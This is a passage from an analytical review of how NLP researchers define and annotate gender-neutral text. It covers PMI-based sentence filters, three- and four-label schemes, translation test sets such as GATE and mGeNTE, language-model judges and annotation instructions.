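The features that predicted the ratings themselves mostly matched familiar stereotypes. Joyful words and interjections such as "wow" went with feminine ratings, and forceful, directive language went with masculine ones. Five of the ten annotators gave masculine ratings to a passage of nutrition advice that told readers "It is vital to understand" how to eat properly. The passage entails nothing about anyone's gender, and ratings from half the annotators are weak grounds for labelling it masculine.

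### Defining neutrality by counting words

Asking readers is slow, and their answers vary. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses a corpus instead. Its method, UnStereoEval, selects pairs of sentences that differ only in their pronouns, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". Both sentences contain a gendered pronoun, so "neutral" here describes the words around it.

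The method starts from pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(w, g) = log [ p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g)) ]

Here p(w) is the probability of a word, p(g) is the probability of a gendered word such as "she", and p(w, g) is the probability of finding the two together. The researchers counted words in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and treated words as together if they fell in the same ten-word window. The score of a word is the difference between two PMIs:

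score(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

A positive score means the word leans towards "she", and a negative score means it leans towards "he". Because p(w) cancels out, the score is the logarithm of a ratio, the word's rate of appearance near "she" divided by its rate near "he". Suppose "kitchen" appears near 26 of every 10,000 uses of "she" and 15 of every 10,000 uses of "he". With natural logarithms, its score is log(26/15), or about 0.55.

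A sentence gets the score of its most extreme word, in either direction. The researchers call this MaxPMI. Take "The mechanic cleaned the kitchen before she left" and its twin with "he", and give the words these invented scores, leaving out the pronoun and common words such as "the":

| Word | Invented score |
|---|---|
| mechanic | −0.70 |
| cleaned | +0.20 |
| kitchen | +0.55 |
| left | +0.05 |

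The sentence gets the most extreme score, −0.70. A pair counts as neutral if the absolute value of this score is no greater than a chosen threshold, so this pair would count as neutral at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.65. If the method used the average, the sentence would score 0.025 and seem almost perfectly neutral, because "mechanic" and "kitchen" would nearly cancel out.

Belem and colleagues applied the filter to WinoBias and Winogender, two widely used sets of test sentences about people in various occupations. At the stricter threshold of 0.65, only 409 of the 1,586 WinoBias pairs (about a quarter) remained, which is unsurprising because WinoBias was designed around occupational stereotypes. To get more sentences, the researchers had ChatGPT write new ones around words with scores near zero, such as "time" and "work".

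They then tested 28 older language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They counted a model as having no preference on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Models had no preference on only about 9% to 41% of pairs, depending on the model and the test set. Tightening the filter changed these figures little. On the shortest of the new sentences, no model's figure moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. The changes reached about 7 points on WinoBias and 12 on Winogender, but only 107 Winogender pairs passed the filter, too few to measure a change precisely.

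The researchers concluded that bias doesn't come only from gender-related words. The figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because the filter had little to remove. ChatGPT had written the new sentences to be neutral, and 84% of the shortest ones passed the stricter threshold.

Belem and colleagues also expected a model that had learned the patterns of its training text to show no preference on neutral pairs. This doesn't follow, because the word score corrects for how common "he" and "she" are, while the test of the models doesn't. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, and every other word in a sentence has a score of zero. A model that reproduced the text faithfully would probably still make "he" about twice as likely, and so would fail the test. One can reasonably call that preference a bias, but the frequency of the pronouns is enough to explain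 it.

Pronoun frequency can't be the whole explanation, because some models preferred "she". On the shortest new sentences at the stricter threshold, the share of pairs on which MPT 30B preferred "she" was 56 percentage points higher than the share on which it preferred "he". For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 51 points in favour of "he". The pronoun is the first word in at least half of these sentences, so the result may depend heavily on how each model tends to begin a sentence.

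On WinoBias, all 28 models leaned towards "he", and the lean grew in all of them under the stricter filter. Llama 2 70B's margin, for example, rose from 56 points to 69. This is probably because the filter removed more of the sentences that pull towards "she". The median occupation word in WinoBias scores −0.23, which is slightly male but well within the threshold. Each sentence in a set can therefore pass the filter while the set as a whole still leans male.

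### What the word scores leave out

The score uses only "she" and "he", and other pairs of gendered words can give very different results. When the researchers ranked words by "wife" and "husband" instead, the ranking was negatively correlated with those from several other pairs. This makes sense because "wife" often appears in sentences about a man. A word near "wife" may describe the wife, her husband or their house, and a count of nearby words doesn't distinguish between them.

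Another problem is that a word has a score only if it appears near both "she" and "he" somewhere in the corpus, which was true of about 46% of the researchers' prepared English vocabulary. Corpus statistics alone also failed to exclude some strongly gendered sentences. "Brad is known for his creativity" met a threshold of 0.5, stricter than either of the main ones, although most readers would find the version with "her" odd. A separate check, in which ChatGPT judged whether each sentence was likely, removed the Brad sentence.

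Six computer science researchers read 100 sentences from each of the new test sets and on average judged 97% of them neutral. This is a small check, but it suggests that the complete procedure mostly produces sentences that readers also find neutral. It doesn't measure how many of the rejected sentences readers would have found neutral.

Later researchers have used PMI to examine other datasets. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calculated it for GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages with pronouns. "Driver" and "mechanic" were among the words most strongly tied to masculine pronouns, and "librarian" and "caretaker" among those most tied to feminine ones. The survey recommends neutralising such words by filtering or by adding gender-swapped versions of the text. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the words most associated with men in SNLI, a collection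 of human-written sentences for testing logical inference, included "surfs", "poker" and "chess". A filter based on SNLI might reject a sentence about chess that a filter based on another corpus would accept.

At least one family of newer small open models still favours masculine pronouns. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) tested these models on Winogender sentences and, unlike UnStereoEval, counted gender-neutral pronouns as a third possible answer. Models trained to fill in blanks chose neutral pronouns much more often than models trained to predict the next word, but both kinds had a strong male lean. Because the sentences were about occupations and had not gone through a PMI filter, the result doesn't show whether the lean would remain in neutral sentences.

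### Neutrality by exclusion or rewriting

A simpler way to get neutral sentences is to remove every sentence that contains certain kinds of words. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) did this with German news in *Understanding or Memorizing?*. They removed sentences that contained articles, other determiners or third-person pronouns, as well as sentences that were dominated by names or very short, which left 9,570 sentences.

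The researchers were studying how models choose between "der", "die" and "das", so they needed sentences without cues to grammatical gender or case. Their rules fit that purpose but would be wrong for a test of bias about people. "Der Tisch ist kaputt" ("The table is broken") fails because of its article, though it isn't about a person. "Krankenschwestern streiken seit Montag in Berlin" ("Nurses have been on strike in Berlin since Monday") would apparently pass because it has no article or pronoun and only one name, even though "Krankenschwestern" is the feminine word for nurses.

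*The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) describes software that lets users make such a dataset for any feature by listing words and excluding every text that contains one of them. A short list can miss words like "pregnant", which a PMI filter would probably catch, since it must appear near "she" much more often than near "he". But someone can check an exclusion rule by reading the list, whereas the result of a PMI filter depends on the corpus, the pair of gendered words and the threshold.

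Researchers can also create such sentences by rewriting gendered ones. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English test sentences about occupations, producing sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." This sentence no longer specifies anyone's gender, but "developer" and "hairdresser" still carry gender stereotypes. The paper used these sentences to find out which gender a translation system chooses for each person in Italian when the English has no explicit cue.

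Rewriting is riskier when the new sentences are supposed to be neutral in every sense. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset of 4,176 sentences in masculine, feminine and neutral versions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the neutral versions by replacing gendered terms while keeping the meaning, after different instructions had been tested on 100 hand-annotated sentences. The original sentences were built around words that imply a gender through stereotypes, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning probably keeps much of the stereotype too. For example, "She is nurturing" becomes "They are nurturing", which no longer states a gender, but many readers may still think of a woman.

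## What the label "neutral" covers, and what it is attached to

Many annotation schemes have only three labels: masculine, feminine and neutral. Annotators then have to use "neutral" for anything that isn't clearly about a man or a woman, which includes at least six different situations:

| Situation | Example | Label in a three-label scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence mentions no person | The shop opens on Saturday. | Neutral |
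| It mentions a person, but nobody in particular | Any applicant may appeal. | Neutral |
| It mentions a particular person, whose gender a reader can't know from the text | The surgeon resigned on Tuesday. | Neutral |
| It mentions a man and a woman | My aunt and uncle run a bakery. | Neutral if the scheme lets the two cancel out, otherwise unclear |
| It mentions a non-binary person | Robin is non-binary and teaches chemistry. | Neutral, because no other label fits |
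| The annotator is unsure whether a word implies a gender | The chauffeur waited outside. | Neutral or masculine, depending on the annotator |

Merging these situations can make the label useless for some purposes. A tester who wants to know which gender a model gives to people can use the sentence about the surgeon, but not the one about the shop, because it mentions nobody. A researcher who wants to know how often a model writes about non-binary people can't find out by counting neutral outputs, because the sentences about Robin and the shop have the same label.

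An extra label may solve only part of the problem. Rekabsaz and Schedl's label for other or multiple genders separates the aunt and uncle from the shop but groups them with Robin.

### Four sets of labels

Dinan and colleagues define four labels: masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. "Neutral" is for characters who are non-binary or who have no gender by definition, such as a magic tree. "Unknown" is for people who may well have a gender that crowd workers can't readily infer, such as the speaker of "Hello!". By these definitions Robin is neutral and the surgeon is unknown, although most schemes would treat the surgeon as a standard neutral case.

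The data don't follow the definitions closely. The researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies automatically, by counting "he", "she" and "they". The words most over-represented in the gender-neutral pages include "tropical", "volcanic", "glacial", "excavated" and "forested". Such pages seem to be about islands and ruins rather than non-binary people, possibly because the software that picked out biographies by their titles mistook some place names for people's names. For another experiment, the researchers used a word list and labelled a text neutral if it had no gendered words, or equal numbers of masculine and feminine ones. That rule gives the same label to the sentences about the shop, the surgeon, and the aunt and uncle.

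The classifiers could answer only masculine, feminine or neutral, so the researchers replaced the "unknown" label during training. When the gender of a speaker or addressee was unknown, they assigned masculine or feminine at random and kept switching the assignment, so that the model would learn to treat the two as equally likely. This is a sensible way to represent doubt between two genders, but it leaves out the possibility that the person is non-binary. It also affected a lot of data, such as the film subtitles, where the addressee's gender was unknown in about 209,000 of 349,000 lines.

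The evaluation set that crowd workers wrote has 2,345 labelled examples, all masculine or feminine. Accuracy on it therefore measures how well the classifiers tell masculine from feminine text, but not whether they recognise neutral text. The only evidence on neutral text comes from the automatically labelled data. In that data, a classifier trained on all three roles correctly identified 82% of the neutral examples in one set of conversations about Wikipedia biographies, 55% in Wikipedia itself and 33% in conversations about images, which is about what guessing among three labels would get.

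*The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) gives label counts before and after merging, so readers can measure how much information merging removes. The corpus contains 58,035 Arabic film subtitles. Annotators gave each one two letters, the first for the speaker and the second for the person addressed. F and M mean feminine and masculine, B means the wording is ambiguous or would be the same for either gender, and N means the sentence doesn't refer to such a person. "I wanna thank you" is BB, and "I have something to say" is BN.

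The researchers then changed every N to B, which left 36,980 sentences (64%) labelled BB. According to the detailed counts, 30,055 of them (81%) originally had at least one N, and two-thirds don't refer to an addressee at all, although a user of this version would naturally assume that they all have a speaker and an addressee whose genders are open. The merger doesn't harm the corpus's main purpose, which is training programs to rewrite sentences to suit the speaker's and addressee's gender, because neither N nor B calls for any rewriting. But it would mislead a tester who wanted sentences addressed to someone of unstated gender.

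Even before the merger, B covered two situations. "What's your name?" is *ma ismuka* to a man and *ma ismuki* to a woman, but Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels, so the two look identical in writing, although a speaker has to choose one pronunciation.

The annotators treated every name as B. They also labelled "You are my husband" as masculine for the addressee and ambiguous for the speaker, because the researchers had told them not to assume that a husband's partner is a woman. The researchers were less strict when they sorted 4,138 English nouns from the subtitles for a separate analysis. They marked "chauffeur" as masculine and "nanny" as feminine, though a man or a woman can do either job.

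Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021), in *gENder-IT*, label words instead of sentences. They took 695 English sentences from TED talks and tagged the nouns and pronouns that refer to people as F, M or A, for ambiguous. They tag a name as A, as in "Vera was dead", unless it belongs to a famous person whose pronouns can be looked up on Wikipedia, so Werner Heisenberg is M.

They didn't tag nouns that already specify a gender, such as "waitress" and "mother", so a sentence without a tag may still be gender-specific. "The waitress smiled" has no tag, and neither does "The shop opens on Saturday". Anyone who collected the untagged sentences as neutral would include both.

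Rescigno and colleagues, whose *ConGA* scheme is from 2026, removed these tags and labelled the English sentences again under new rules, with the same three letters. In the Italian translations they used only F and M, and left a word untagged if its form doesn't reveal a gender. The two rounds of English labels came out quite differently:

| Tag | *gENder-IT* | *ConGA* |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 138 | 294 |
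| Masculine | 190 | 356 |
| Ambiguous | 622 | 909 |
| Total | 950 | 1,559 |

Rescigno and colleagues don't explain where the 609 extra tags came from. Vanmassenhove and Monti worked on both datasets, so the increase probably reflects a change in the rules more than a disagreement about what gender is.

The linguist who labelled *ConGA* followed written rules that, according to the paper, ensured "objective and consistent labelling". Neither Rescigno and colleagues nor Vanmassenhove and Monti report an agreement figure, so nobody knows how reliable either set of labels is. Written rules surely help, but some of these still need judgement. For example, the linguist had to tag a person as F or M if the context "strongly implied" a gender, and another linguist might judge the same context differently. If a second person had labelled even 100 of the sentences, we would have some idea of how much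 the labels depend on one person's judgement.

### Ambiguous in English, or ambiguous in translation

In translation research, whether a person's gender counts as ambiguous can depend on the language being translated into. For *GATE*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) collected about 2,000 English sentences for each of Spanish, French and Italian to test programs that turn a masculine translation into a feminine one, or the reverse. They counted a person's gender as ambiguous only if the English leaves it open *and* some word in the translation reveals it.

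One of their sentences has three people in it: "I heard the thief insult his interlocutor."

- **The thief** is a man, because of "his", and so isn't ambiguous.
- **The interlocutor** could be a man or a woman, and the Italian has to use either *interlocutore* or *interlocutrice*. This person counts as ambiguous.
- **The speaker** could also be a man or a woman, but "I heard" is *ho sentito* in Italian whoever says it. This person doesn't count.

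The condition makes sense for testing rewriting programs, which have nothing to change when the translation doesn't show the speaker's gender. But it means nobody can label the English sentence without knowing the target language. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "I am going to the market", the speaker is ambiguous for a translation into Hindi, where the verb changes with the speaker's gender, but not for one into Spanish, where the sentence is the same for everyone. The label can even depend on the particular translation. Rarrick and colleagues point out that a machine may translate one of their sentences without revealing gender, and the sentence then has no ambiguous person by their definition.

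Garg and colleagues dropped the condition about the translation because they wanted a single program that could find people of ambiguous gender in English sentences, whatever the target language. GATE's labels left out people like the speaker who heard the thief, so they no longer fitted the definition, and annotators had to go through the sentences again.

The finished test sets give a rough idea of how much the condition matters. The Portuguese and Russian sets each have 3,083 sentences, and annotators found an ambiguous person in 2,764 and 2,765 of them, respectively. The translation has alternative masculine and feminine wordings in 2,435 of the Portuguese sentences but only 1,847 of the Russian ones. So under GATE's condition, about 88% of the sentences with an ambiguous person would still count for Portuguese and 67% for Russian.

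They also had to re-annotate MT-GenEval, an existing set of sentences in which the context makes somebody's gender clear. They wanted to use it to check that a translation system doesn't offer alternatives when the gender is already clear. But about half of the English sentences also mentioned a person of ambiguous gender whom nobody had marked. In "The nurse said she had called the plumber", for example, the nurse is a woman, but the plumber could be anyone. A system that offered both a male and a female plumber would be right, but it would have been marked wrong under the old labels.

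### Words, people, sentences and documents

The original MT-GenEval labels were correct for the people they covered, but a label for one person was treated as if it described the whole sentence. How gendered a text looks also depends on whether sentences or words are labelled. In the Arabic corpus, 36% of the sentences are gendered for the speaker or the addressee, but only 6.5% of the words are. Both figures come from the same annotation, in which annotators rewrote each gendered sentence for the opposite gender and a program then marked the words that differed.

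Word labels are precise, but they don't show which words refer to the same person, so Rescigno and colleagues number the people in each sentence. In one example, the translation system TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" using *asciutta* (feminine) for "dry" and *bravo* (masculine) for "nice". The tags F and M alone would suggest a woman and a man, but F1 and M1 show that the system gave one person two genders.

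Labelling each person separately also shows how many translations are possible. "The secretary was angry with the boss" doesn't specify either person's gender, so it has four possible Spanish translations. According to Garg and colleagues, earlier systems offered only two, one with both people masculine and one with both feminine, because they treated gender as a property of the sentence. Each additional person whose gender is ambiguous doubles the number of possible translations. One sentence in *gENder-IT*, about the world's best protein folder, has three such people and so eight possible Italian translations.

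Garg and colleagues trained a program to tag each person in an English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Across their six test sets, 90% to 93% of its "ambiguous" tags were correct, compared with 69% to 75% of its masculine and feminine tags. Gnadt and colleagues found the opposite: their own method was least accurate when it answered "unknown". The difference may depend more on how common each label is than on how hard it is to assign. If most people in a set are ambiguous, even a few of them wrongly tagged as masculine will make up a large share of the masculine tags.

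At the other extreme, a single label can cover a whole document. Dinan and colleagues gave each Wikipedia biography a gender label and applied it to every paragraph on the page. A paragraph about a woman's father would therefore be labelled "feminine", even if all its pronouns were "he". This method produces millions of training examples with little effort, but the labels describe the subject of the page and not necessarily the people in the paragraph.

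Some schemes label a whole sentence after judging only part of it. The translators who checked Rowe and colleagues' sentences judged only the gender of the grammatical subject. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), evaluators judged only the parts of 1,800 Italian translations that had to be made neutral. To help them, the researchers marked the gendered words in a reference translation. Judging only these parts saves effort and keeps evaluators from being distracted by other faults, but they may overlook a gendered word that the system added elsewhere.

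### One gendered word decides the label

A scheme that gives one label to a sentence mentioning several people needs a rule for cases where only some of them are described neutrally. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) counts a translation as neutral only if it is neutral about every person it mentions. Its dataset, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). A good translation should keep the gender in the half of the sentences where the English specifies one, and avoid adding one in the other half.

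Suppose that three systems translate "A commissioner, a pensioner and a teacher signed the letter" into German and use these words:

| System | Commissioner | Pensioner | Teacher | Label for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kommissionsmitglied (neutral) | Person im Ruhestand (neutral) | Lehrkraft (neutral) | Neutral |
| B | Kommissionsmitglied (neutral) | Person im Ruhestand (neutral) | Lehrer (masculine) | Gendered |
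| C | Kommissar (masculine) | Rentner (masculine) | Lehrer (masculine) | Gendered |

The rule ignores the feminine grammatical gender of "Person" and "Lehrkraft". System B avoided gender for two of the three people, but it gets the same label as system C, which avoided it for none. If the label depended on the majority of people in the sentence, B would be labelled neutral.

The strict rule is reasonable if the aim is a text that assumes nobody's gender, since a single gendered word such as "Lehrer" defeats that aim. But the rule also makes a sentence less likely to count as neutral the more people it mentions. If a system avoids gender for each person 80% of the time, independently, then 80% of its translations of one-person sentences will be neutral, but only about 51% of its translations of three-person sentences will be (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

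A single label works even less well when an English sentence states one person's gender and leaves another's open, because the right translation is partly gendered and partly neutral. Savoldi and colleagues removed this problem by editing such sentences until everyone in them needed the same treatment. They made between 621 and 702 changes for each of the three languages they added to an older Italian dataset. About 60% of the changes balanced the numbers of men and women, and most of the remaining 250 to 280 per language presumably simplified mixed sentences. When experts later labelled translations by hand for a separate analysis, they also discarded any that were partly neutral. These decisions make the labels cleaner, but as a result the dataset provides little evidence about ordinary sentences like the one about the nurse and the plumber.

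The word-level labels in mGeNTE are more informative about mixed cases, and the researchers did measure agreement on these labels. Two annotators marked the gendered words in 200 sentences per language, and their Dice coefficients were between 0.92 and 0.95. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of words that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of the number of words that each marked. Words that neither marked aren't counted, so the large number of neutral words can't inflate the result.

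### How well models apply the rule

Checking automatically whether a translation is neutral is hard because there are many ways to avoid gender. When three professional translators each wrote a neutral version of the same sentence, identical versions turned up only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. A program that looks for particular words will therefore miss many acceptable translations. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) found the same problem with gendered translations. Metrics that relied on lists of expected words left at least 20% of the samples in each test set unscored, often because the translation system had used a synonym or a different construction.

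Savoldi and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead. It receives the English sentence and its translation, and works in steps:

1. It picks out every phrase in the translation that refers to people.
2. It labels each phrase masculine, feminine or neutral, ignoring purely grammatical gender.
3. It checks whether the English justifies any masculine or feminine phrase. Names don't count as justification.
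4. It labels the whole translation neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered.

To test this, native speakers labelled 1,000 machine translations as neutral or gendered. GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with them on 92%, and its macro-F1 was 0.87. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B had an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.80, although its accuracies in the four languages average 87%.

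| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 72B macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Macro-F1 is lower than accuracy in every row, and the gap is widest in Greek for GPT-4o and in Greek and Italian for Qwen. The lower macro-F1 suggests that the judges did worse on the rarer label. That label was probably "neutral", since the systems they were judging often failed to produce neutral translations. If so, the judges were least reliable on the cases the dataset was designed to count.

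The judge's instructions also have a loophole, because a masculine phrase counts as correct if the English contains any masculine cue, whoever the cue refers to. In "The commissioner said he would meet the pensioners", the "he" would also justify a masculine word for the pensioners. This seldom matters in mGeNTE, because the researchers edited out most mixed sentences, but anyone using the same judge on ordinary text would need to change the instructions.

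Labelling the phrases first probably makes a judge more accurate. The rule depends on every person in the sentence, and a judge that has to list them is less likely to overlook one. Savoldi and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because they didn't test a prompt without the phrase labels. They used the prompt that had worked best of those tried in an earlier study by Piergentili and colleagues. The step is still useful, since someone who doubts a label can see which phrase led to it.

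Other evaluations don't need one label to cover everyone in a sentence. The judge in *Fine-grained Gender Control* considers one named person at a time. It receives the English sentence, the translation, the person and the gender they should have. This works well for mixed sentences, but someone has to specify the people and their genders beforehand.

*FairQE* (2026) compares prepared translations, so nobody has to decide whether a new translation is neutral. It tests quality estimation models, which score a translation without a correct one to compare it with. If the English is ambiguous, the test divides the score for a feminine translation by the score for an otherwise equivalent masculine one, and a fair model should give a ratio of 1. A second ratio divides the score for a neutral translation by the score for a gendered one, and is above 1 if the model favours the neutral version. If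 the English specifies a gender, the test counts how often the model scores the correct gender higher. The label on the English sentence determines which test applies, so a sentence containing a plumber whom nobody had marked would go into the wrong test.

Models can label English sentences as gendered or neutral fairly well, at least in mGeNTE. Savoldi and colleagues had five open models label each sentence before translating it, and the models' average macro-F1 scores for labelling were between 0.88 and 0.94. But the models often gave a sentence a gendered translation after labelling it neutral.

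The researchers also analysed which parts of the prompt most influenced the labels that Qwen 2.5 72B chose. For gendered sentences, words such as "he" and "her" were often among the strongest influences. For neutral sentences, the sentence itself had little influence. They concluded that the model looks for explicit gender cues and labels a sentence neutral by default if it finds none. This approach works in mGeNTE because its neutral sentences are by design the ones without such cues. It would probably fail on "The patient is pregnant" if the labelling scheme counted gender that readers can infer. The finding also gives no reason to think that the model could distinguish the surgeon example from the shop example.

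## What annotators are told to decide

An annotator labelling "The patient is pregnant" needs to know whether the label concerns the wording or what a reader would conclude from it, and can learn this only from the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of writing such instructions. Prescriptive instructions set one rule, which annotators apply whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own reading, and researchers treat the differences between readings as information.

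### One rule or each reader's judgement

A prescriptive scheme could have the rule "count only pronouns and nouns that specify a gender", so annotators would label the sentence about the pregnant patient neutral. If the rule were instead "count facts about bodies", they would label it feminine. Annotators who understand the rule should all choose the same label.

A descriptive scheme would have readers answer a question like "What gender, if any, do you take the patient to have?" If 85 of 100 readers answer "a woman" and 15 answer "I can't tell", the result is that split, which is what the researchers want to know. A majority vote would replace it with the single label "feminine".

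Prescriptive instructions work best when the labels serve as an answer key. Developers of an English–Italian translation system have to decide whether it should translate "the pregnant patient" as *la paziente* (feminine) or offer the masculine form as well. A survey of readers can only inform that decision. If the developers write down a rule, other people can object to it, for example because it misgenders pregnant trans men. Disagreement between annotators is also useful, since it means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

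Descriptive instructions are better when the question is about readers. Applying a rule can't show whether a text without pronouns still conveys gender to them, because whoever wrote the rule has already decided the answer. Wan and colleagues' ratings of physical descriptions are descriptive in this sense. Such ratings can show that nearly everyone associates one description with men while readers are divided about another, a difference that is lost if both are labelled "gendered".

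Both approaches have drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of people's views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Three are far too few, because if 85% of readers take the pregnant patient to be a woman, three randomly chosen readers will all say so about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and the label will look unanimous. Researchers also can't easily tell whether a dissenting annotator reads the sentence differently or clicked the wrong button. Prescriptive rules never cover every case, so annotators have to use their own judgement for the rest.

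Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on labels for hate speech. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 crowd workers in the UK:

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
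| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The workers given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their personal opinion, so it isn't enough to ask for an objective answer and add a sentence or two of definition. The detailed guidelines did raise agreement. The gain would probably be smaller for gender labels, because many of them are easy, while these posts were difficult ones on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

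Some instructions on gender mix the two approaches. According to Rescigno and colleagues, *gENder-IT* tags a word as "ambiguous" when "no assumption can or should be made" about the person's gender. Most readers can make an assumption about a pregnant patient's gender, but an annotator who thinks they shouldn't has no way of knowing whether "can" or "should" takes priority. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the approaches, because the resulting labels neither record what readers think nor apply one rule consistently. Of the 11 datasets of abusive language they reviewed, two didn't clearly follow either approach.

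### Different questions for workers and models

MSMGenderBias, the set of 893 search passages from Mousavian and colleagues, is prescriptive, but the researchers asked people and models different questions. They asked crowd workers whether a passage was *explicitly talking about* a specific gender, and language models whether it *showed bias toward* one. Both had the same three labels (male, female and neutral), and the researchers measured how often their answers matched.

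The two questions can have different answers:

- **"The judge grew up in Leeds, and she retired in 2010."** This is explicitly about a woman, so a worker should answer "female". A model could reasonably answer "neutral", because the sentence isn't biased towards anyone.
- **"Nursing suits gentle people who like to please others."** A worker should answer "neutral", because the researchers told workers to ignore associations with words such as "nurse", "jewelry" and "soldier". The models had no such instruction, and a model could take the stereotype as bias towards women.

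Mousavian and colleagues tried to align the two sets of instructions. Under both, annotators must consider how often gendered words appear and whether the passage treats the genders in a balanced way. But "bias toward" a gender can mean favouring it or just focusing on it, and the worked examples for the models include both. One is an argument that men make great entrepreneurs. Another is about how tough it can be to be a mother, which focuses on women without favouring them.

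The workers' own criteria can also conflict. One passage describes a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who had trouble managing "her sons's hair". A worker who counts words will call the passage neutral, because it has two masculine words ("his" and "sons") and two feminine ones ("mother" and "her"). A worker who asks whom it is about will call it male, because the patient is a boy. Mousavian and colleagues use this passage to show that counting words can miss a bias towards men. The passage does show that a count can miss whom a text is about, but calling a case report biased because the patient is a boy seems a stretch.

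The workers agreed only moderately. Nobody has tested how much of their disagreement came from the instructions, but workers could have followed the same guidelines and still disagreed if they prioritized different criteria.

### Worked examples that change the rule

The workers also saw seven labelled examples, some of which imply rules that are missing from the definitions. By definition, a male passage includes terms that refer to the male gender. But a sentence about Elon Musk as an entrepreneur, inventor and business magnate is labelled "male" although it has no "he" or "man". Another example lists six successful computer scientists: Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Linus Torvalds, Geoffrey Hinton, Grace Hopper and Mark Zuckerberg. It is also labelled "male", although Hopper was a woman.

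A worker can infer from these examples that names count, and that five men outweigh one woman. But it is unclear whether workers should go by first names or by what they know about the people. Workers who know who Hopper was might label a sentence about "Hopper" female, while others might label it neutral. It is also unclear how unbalanced a list has to be to count as male or female. Read literally, the definition allows "neutral" only if a passage is about men and women equally, so a list of 11 men and 10 women would be male.

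Neither neutral example is about a particular person. One is about how to look beautiful at your wedding, and the other is about the materials used in jewellery. Workers therefore have no example to follow for a sentence like "The surgeon resigned on Tuesday". For "The patient is pregnant", the word "explicitly" suggests answering "neutral", while the Musk example suggests using what they know and answering "female".

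*Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2023), an older dataset, has a different convention for names. It contains 118 neutral search queries, such as "how to become ceo". Each query has one passage that answers it and one that doesn't, both written in male, female and neutral versions, for 708 passages in all. The versions differ only in their gendered words. One passage describes what matters for "men aiming to obtain and carry out the job of CEO", and its other versions replace "men" with "women" or "people".

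Two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the passages for ambiguity. In a list of important scientists, the names Sara Josephine Baker, Ben Barres and Lauren Esposito became "Baker", "Barres" and "Esposito", and Krieg and colleagues count the shortened list as neutral. It is neutral for readers who don't recognise the names, but a crowd worker who does, and who has learned from the Musk example to use such knowledge, might label it differently.

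Mousavian and colleagues used passages from Grep-BiasIR whose intended label was obvious as test questions, and discarded the work of anyone who got more than 20% of them wrong. These questions are good at catching people who click at random, but they don't show whether the remaining workers would agree on how to label a list of surnames.

### A prompt is a set of instructions

A language model that labels text also works from instructions, namely its prompt. Mousavian and colleagues tried versions of their prompt with no worked example, with one and with three. These are the resulting kappas between each model's labels and the human ones on MSMGenderBias:

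| Model | No example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no instruction training) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

All five models agreed with people more with one example than with none, but less with three than with one. Changing the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made more difference than switching from it to GPT-4o, a much larger model.

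We can estimate what changed by rearranging the formula for kappa, as with BUG. With no example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right about 74.8% of the passages, and its kappa was 0.218:

chance agreement = (0.748 − 0.218) / (1 − 0.218) ≈ 0.68

People labelled 71% of the passages neutral. A chance agreement of 0.68 implies that the model labelled about 94% of them neutral, assuming it always gave one of the three labels. The same calculation gives about 75% with one example and 93% with three, so the model labelled far too many passages neutral except when it had exactly one example.

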